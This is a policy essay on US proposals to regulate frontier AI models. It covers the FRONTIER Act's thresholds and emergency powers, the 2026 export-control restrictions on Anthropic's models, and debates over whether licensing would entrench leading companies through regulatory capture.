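In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would let an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security narrow the definition of a frontier model by raising its threshold of 10^26 operations, but not widen it by lowering the threshold. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, by contrast, requires a new act of Congress to raise or lower its threshold.

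The FRONTIER Act requires more of bigger companies:

- Any developer of a frontier model must publish a report on its capabilities and risks when releasing it.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending must also hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

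The Under Secretary could also raise the dollar amounts. At least every two years, the official would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. No change could take effect for at least 180 days.

The Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds, so officials can't lower them to reach smaller companies. But the bill also tells the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. If developers learn to build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary can't follow that instruction, because doing so would require lowering the threshold.

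The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". The power is narrow in whom it covers, but less so in what it lets officials require, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, review them every year and update them as "necessary or appropriate". The main restraint is the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Officials couldn't stretch the definition to cover biased hiring or lost jobs.

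Much would depend on the Under Secretary, whom the bill barely describes. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the position exists because of a single line in the definitions. Under that line, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary. It doesn't mention Senate confirmation, which the 2024 model bill required for its Administrator.

The FRONTIER Act would also create emergency powers, allowing the Secretary of Commerce to restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times by making a new finding on current facts. An order could therefore outlast the one-year emergency in the Center's bill without a vote in Congress, though it would apply to named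 models and not to the whole industry. The developer could get a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order. However, no court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds.

Obernolte and Trahan had earlier released a much longer discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would write the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law as part of the Commerce Department. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft, the Center would develop voluntary guidelines and license outside auditors. Developers would have to publish a report by the time they released a new frontier model, but wouldn't need the government's permission to release it. Using an existing body suited the White House, which had told Congress in its policy framework not to create "any new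 federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP's *A View from DC*.

The draft covers many of the harms that senators raised in 2023, but assigns responsibility for them to other parts of the government. For example, the Labor Department would study job losses, and prosecutors could seek higher penalties for fraud committed with AI. This helps protect against a widening mandate, since the office that deals with catastrophic risks has less reason to take on employment if another department already covers it.

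At least part of the draft would also expire after three years. Trahan's office mentions this limit only for the provision overriding state laws, but the Cato Institute reads it as applying to most of the major provisions, including the Center itself. Cato's reading would fit the draft's funding, which runs from 2027 to 2029. A regulator that needs Congress to renew it every few years has good reason to stay close to its mandate. But Cato doubts that a system that might shut down so soon could be sustained, and a company facing a costly new rule might wait for the law to expire.

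Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was privately circulating a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the text on October 16, 2026. The government could block a model only by first showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act before a judge, who may review the decision later. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic is one of the companies it would regulate. Still, of all these proposals, the draft would leave officials the least room to expand their reach on their own.

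### Export controls in June 2026

While Congress considered these limits, the Trump administration was already restricting models without a new agency or statute. Its attitude had changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the White House had until then spent months dismissing concerns about AI's national security risks and mostly dealt with the subject by trying to override state safety laws.

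In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reports that the administration was still withholding information about the framework in early November.

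None of the 2023 and 2024 proposals dealt with this route to scope expansion. Congress wrote export controls to keep goods, software and technical knowledge away from foreign buyers who might threaten national security, but officials used them to take an American company's products off the market. There was no compute threshold to lower or list of dangerous capabilities to extend, so a rule about who may change the boundary would not have applied. The episode weakens the argument that the country can avoid an overreaching regulator by not creating one. It doesn't show that official reach will spread to ordinary software, since the government withdrew only two models, both at the frontier, for less than three weeks.

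A new agency would not have prevented it either, since the Commerce Department would still have had its export powers. The FRONTIER Act is meant to close that gap by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop a restriction imposed on that ground in any other way. But the ban covers only restrictions imposed for that reason. Officials who restricted a model to keep it from foreign users could argue that they were enforcing export law, and a court would have to determine their real motive.

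Even if the ban had applied in June 2026, the Secretary might have lawfully reached the same result. A provisional order could have kept Anthropic's models off the market for 45 days, more than twice as long as they were actually unavailable. But the Secretary would have had to identify the danger in writing, tell Anthropic what would get the order lifted, and send Congress a copy within three days.

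## Whether licensing would protect the leading companies

Even an agency that regulated only frontier models could come to serve the companies it oversees, a problem economists call regulatory capture. In 2023 several critics suspected that capture was the purpose of licensing, and that Altman wanted licences because OpenAI could get one and its competitors might not.

### How a permit can shut out competitors

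The argument that licensing would protect the leading companies starts with fixed costs. A permit application takes lawyers, security staff, outside testers and months of waiting, and much of that costs the same whoever applies. Suppose it came to $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a startup with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it. The large company could also keep selling its older models while it waited for a decision, whereas a startup with a single product would have nothing to sell until it was approved.

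An agency writing licensing standards would probably start from the practices of the companies that build frontier models, because many of the people who know how to test those models work there. Rivals would have to copy those practices or persuade officials that an alternative was as safe. Developers who publish their models' weights might be unable to comply at all, since they can't monitor or recall a downloaded model.

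A narrow mandate answers part of this charge. A threshold of 10^26 operations, or the $1 billion exemption in the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill, would exempt nearly every startup. But the agency would then deal mainly with a handful of very powerful companies and depend on them for information and experienced recruits. An agency with a broad mandate would be harder for a few giants to dominate because it would hear from many more kinds of company, but it would also require many newcomers to get permits. Even under a narrow mandate, a startup trying to overtake OpenAI would eventually have to cross the threshold, and would need its first permit just as it became a serious competitor.

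The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal with about the narrowest scope possible. It would regulate the large frontier developers as organisations, with duties that depend on the company's characteristics and not on a particular model or use. A small firm that adapted another company's frontier model would presumably have no duties. But the regulator would deal only with the biggest AI companies, which is the situation that people worried about capture most want to avoid.

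### Warnings at the 2023 hearing

The senators heard these arguments at the hearing where Altman made his proposal. Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with Congress for regulation, and Graham asked Altman why he was so willing to have an agency. Altman answered that the technology had serious downsides as well as benefits.

Welch later asked the witnesses what could go wrong with an agency. According to Hendrix's transcript, Altman himself raised the danger of a burden that "a company like us could handle" and a smaller one couldn't. Marcus then named regulatory capture as "the other obvious peril". He described a government that appears to act while "nothing really happens", and that keeps out "the little players" because only big ones can carry the burden. On this account, the public bears the expense of regulation but is no safer, because the rules are weak. Marcus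 still wanted an agency, preferably at cabinet level.

Booker was worried that a few companies already controlled much of people's lives and that the same companies were backing the new AI developers, with Microsoft behind OpenAI and Google behind Anthropic. Altman replied that only a small number of companies would be able to build the most advanced models, which had dangers but also the benefit of giving the government fewer companies to watch. That would help a safety regulator, but a regulator is also easiest to capture when it oversees only a few companies.

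When Booker asked about companies with the power to influence Washington, Altman called for "incredible scrutiny" of OpenAI and its competitors. He also said that OpenAI was spreading the technology widely by letting other businesses build on its models. But those businesses are OpenAI's customers, and a licensing system could protect OpenAI from rivals while still allowing its customers to buy from it.

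Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he was proposing. Altman said he loved his current job, but offered to recommend people who would be. He also promised Kennedy more detail on the tests that models should have to pass. Neither offer was improper, since Kennedy had asked for help, but they show how naturally a regulated company can end up suggesting both the regulator's standards and its staff.

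Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and that this had been happening in the US for a hundred years. He preferred to let people sue the companies, but four months later he co-sponsored a framework centred on an independent oversight body.

The framework doesn't explain Hawley's change of mind, but it looks like a bargain with Blumenthal. At the hearing, Hawley had conceded that "maybe this agency would be different", and Blumenthal had responded warmly to the idea of a right to sue. The text in AGORA includes both men's ideas. People could sue AI companies when a model breached their privacy, violated their civil rights or caused other legally recognised harm. The senators also wanted conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff, to guard against capture and the revolving door between government and industry.

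The right to sue partly addresses Hawley's concern. If the oversight body went easy on a company, an injured person, and perhaps a state attorney general, could still sue without the body's permission. But a captured agency can also harm a startup by refusing it a licence. The startup would have no claim under this provision, because no AI model injured it, and would have to challenge the refusal instead. Lawsuits also add a cost that large companies can bear more easily than small ones.

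Conflict-of-interest rules have a similar gap. They can stop an official from holding shares in a company or seeking a job there, but they do little about an honest official who depends on the company's engineers to understand its models. Blumenthal had this dependence in mind when he said that companies would outrun an agency without scientific expertise.

### The critics outside Congress

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI startups, published perhaps the best-known version of the charge three weeks after the hearing. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he borrowed an old account of Prohibition, in which Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers supported it because it was good for business. He argued that the bootleggers of AI were chief executives who wanted a government-approved cartel, safe from startups and open-source competition.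 He cited as a precedent the Dodd–Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. He wrote that it was supposed to deal with banks that were too big to fail, but those banks had since grown much larger.

The banks' growth after the act doesn't show that the act caused it. Even if Andreessen is right that the "bootleggers" support regulation because they would profit from it, the "Baptists", who sincerely believe it is needed, may be right too, since a rule that profits a chief executive can also be one the public needs.

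In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were stoking fears of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. These critics also had interests at stake, since Meta was publishing its models' weights and Ng, like Andreessen, invests in startups.

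In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the cost of building capable models was falling too fast for licensing to keep them from people who would misuse them. They also argued that licensing would concentrate the industry, and that if most products relied on the same few models, a flaw in one could cause failures in many places at once. Their objection is about safety and doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so supporters of licensing can't answer it by pointing to the size of the danger.

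Academic evidence on capture in AI policy is more limited. Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing policy through agenda-setting, and 13 through advocacy. Such interviews show how insiders think influence works, but not how often it succeeds. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. Weak regulation is almost the opposite of Andreessen's cartel, and its remedy would be a stronger agency.

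Large companies have opposed regulation by arguing that it would hurt small developers. When New York was considering the bill that became the RAISE Act, IBM and Meta argued that it would place unworkable burdens on small developers, PYMNTS reported. The sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, replied that it would apply only to companies spending at least $100 million to train frontier models. If Bores was right, the bill would not have burdened the small firms that IBM and Meta said they were concerned about.

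### Ethics rules and scoring in the 2024 model bill

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill included detailed rules against regulatory capture. According to Zvi's summary, senior officials of the proposed agency could not own AI-related stock or have worked at a frontier lab within the previous three years. After leaving, they could not lobby for three years and could take only "reasonable compensation". Zvi worried about the revolving door but wondered if these rules were too harsh.

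Under the three-year rule, a researcher who left OpenAI when it released ChatGPT in November 2022 would not have been eligible for a senior post until November 2025, when much of what they knew about training models would have been out of date. The bill tried to make up for this by letting the Administration hire faster than other agencies and pay 150% of base salary in many posts. Private technical evaluators would also have helped the panels judge applications, and their ties to the industry could matter as much as those of the officials.

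The Administration would have picked each panel's judges at random. Zvi thought this would make decisions unpredictable for companies and do little for safety. But a company also can't easily win favor with its judges if it doesn't know who they will be, an advantage he doesn't mention.

For smaller applicants, the bill promised "support for small business" and exempted research, open-source and fast-track applications from fees, but it set no fee amounts. Zvi thought any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous. Fees would probably have been a minor part of the burden, because the Administration could also have required outside audits, attempts by hired hackers to break into the applicant's systems, limits on computing power, and liability insurance, none of which the fee exemption would have covered.

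The scoring rules would have worked against newcomers more directly. An applicant would have earned credit for its insurance and incident-reporting plans, for a "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities", and for its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its safety plans. A company training its first large model has no record of forecasting and little reputation. Zvi wrote that this could be "a prelude to denying Elon Musk a permit, or generally locking out newcomers". He also saw a risk for developers raising money, who might assemble an expensive training operation without knowing what score would be enough.

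There is a reasonable case for these criteria. A safety plan is of little use if the company can't afford to carry it out, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission looks at an applicant's finances before it licenses a reactor. Zvi, despite his discomfort, accepted that the alternative has a drawback too. If officials may not consider whether a company is trustworthy, the written rules have to be strict enough to stop a company determined to get around them, and every company has to follow those stricter rules. But the bill could have asked for proof of funds and qualified staff without scoring reputation, a criterion that is much easier to abuse.

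The bill also had a grandfather clause for existing systems. The leading companies could have kept their current models on the market, while a challenger with a new model of similar ability might have needed four permits to catch up. That advantage would have faded as the old models became obsolete, but the companies would have earned income from them in the meantime.

### The Romney bill's line about new entrants

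In December 2024, Mitt Romney, a Republican from Utah, and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with the power to prohibit a model's deployment. The bill addressed the worry about protecting incumbents by stating that new requirements should "not bar new entrants who will help drive innovation and discovery".

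That line appears under the heading "Sense of Congress", where legislators record opinions that are not legally binding, so a startup that lost its case before the Office could not have enforced it.

The bill's operative provisions did more for newcomers. They covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for work in fields such as biology, chemistry or hacking. Officials would have judged a model by its test results, using standard rubrics, and by the developer's compliance with the rules. They would not have scored reputation. The tests could cover only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. If the Office prohibited a model, it had to explain why. The bill also required eight named agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, to each lend the Office at least one employee for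 at least a year. Those employees would have given the Office some expertise that didn't come from the companies under review.

The bill could still have burdened small firms. It would have counted anyone who fine-tuned a covered model as a developer, so a startup that adapted a very large open model could have faced the same review as the model's original maker. A review could have taken 90 days, a second review another 90, and an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce 90 more. OpenAI could have survived a nine-month delay to one model, but a company with only one product might not have. The bill expired two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

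### What OpenAI asked for later

In 2023, Altman answered the charge by saying that regulatory pressure should fall mostly on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. He told Kennedy that he held no equity in OpenAI, and Marcus, who was not an ally, said Altman's fears were sincere. But Marcus also pointed out that OpenAI had come to depend on Microsoft, so Altman's own finances don't show what the company stood to gain from licensing.

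If Altman had wanted licensing as a barrier against competitors, he might have been expected to keep asking for it, but he criticized prior approval when he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025. Cristiano Lima-Strong reported in a summary for Tech Policy Press that Altman called it "disastrous" to make developers vet their systems before release. The question Altman answered was narrower. According to a machine transcript from Coconote, the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process", and Altman said he thought that would be disastrous. Cruz used similar wording in Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, where he said that all four witnesses had rejected a "heavy-handed regulatory approach".

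Altman agreed with a loaded description, and he could still have favoured a lighter permit for a few frontier models. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and he had recommended one to the Senate two years earlier. When asked at the 2025 hearing whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set AI standards, a much milder idea, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He suggested that industry could work out the right standards itself, according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*. He did support "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* She found a notable absence of references to AI safety, which he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023.

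Zvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with a mood that had changed a great deal. That seems the most likely explanation. If so, neither testimony is a good guide to what he believes. The reversal counts against the simplest version of the capture charge, that he backed licensing to protect OpenAI's lead, because by 2025 ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users and OpenAI had a bigger lead to protect. It doesn't rule out a more cynical version, in which endorsing a licence in 2023 earned goodwill and carried little risk because Congress was unlikely to create one.

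In 2023 Altman wanted an agency that could revoke licences. By June 2026 OpenAI was asking for regulation again, but of a different kind. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation conduct mandatory evaluations of the most capable models before release. The Center would have no power "to approve or block deployments", and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

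The blueprint also says that regulation should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". It does this better than licensing would, because officials would have no power to block a release and so couldn't keep out a newcomer by refusing it a permit. The blueprint would also subject OpenAI to annual audits, whistleblower protections and continued liability for severe harms.

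Other parts of the proposal would suit a large incumbent. Overriding the state laws would reduce the number of regulators OpenAI faces, but the public would have fewer to rely on if the federal one became lax. AI researchers could serve "temporary tours of duty" in government, the kind of movement that the 2024 model bill's three-year bars were meant to prevent. Federal agencies could use a frontier system only after it had gone through a recognised safety evaluation, in which evaluators would assess the system together with its safeguards. This approach would favour a company that runs its models on its own servers over one that publishes weights, because anyone who downloads a model can remove the safeguards.

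Overall, OpenAI's blueprint looks more like the weak regulation that Wei's experts feared than the cartel that Andreessen described. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted in August that Anthropic and Google had also published blueprints. Lawmakers need to hear from the companies that know the technology best, but when three of the leading developers give Congress drafts, their preferences become the starting point for everyone else.

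The 2026 arrangement had none of the published criteria that any of these plans would require. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's review of new models is "voluntary" in name only, because the administration punishes companies that don't comply. Its main example is the use of export controls against Anthropic. It also points out that the government had earlier acted against Anthropic for trying to negotiate the terms of its classified work, and that OpenAI signed its own contract with the Defense Department a day later. In September Altman called the review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). That may have been accurate, but he had little reason to criticize the review while OpenAI's next release depended on the goodwill of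 officials.
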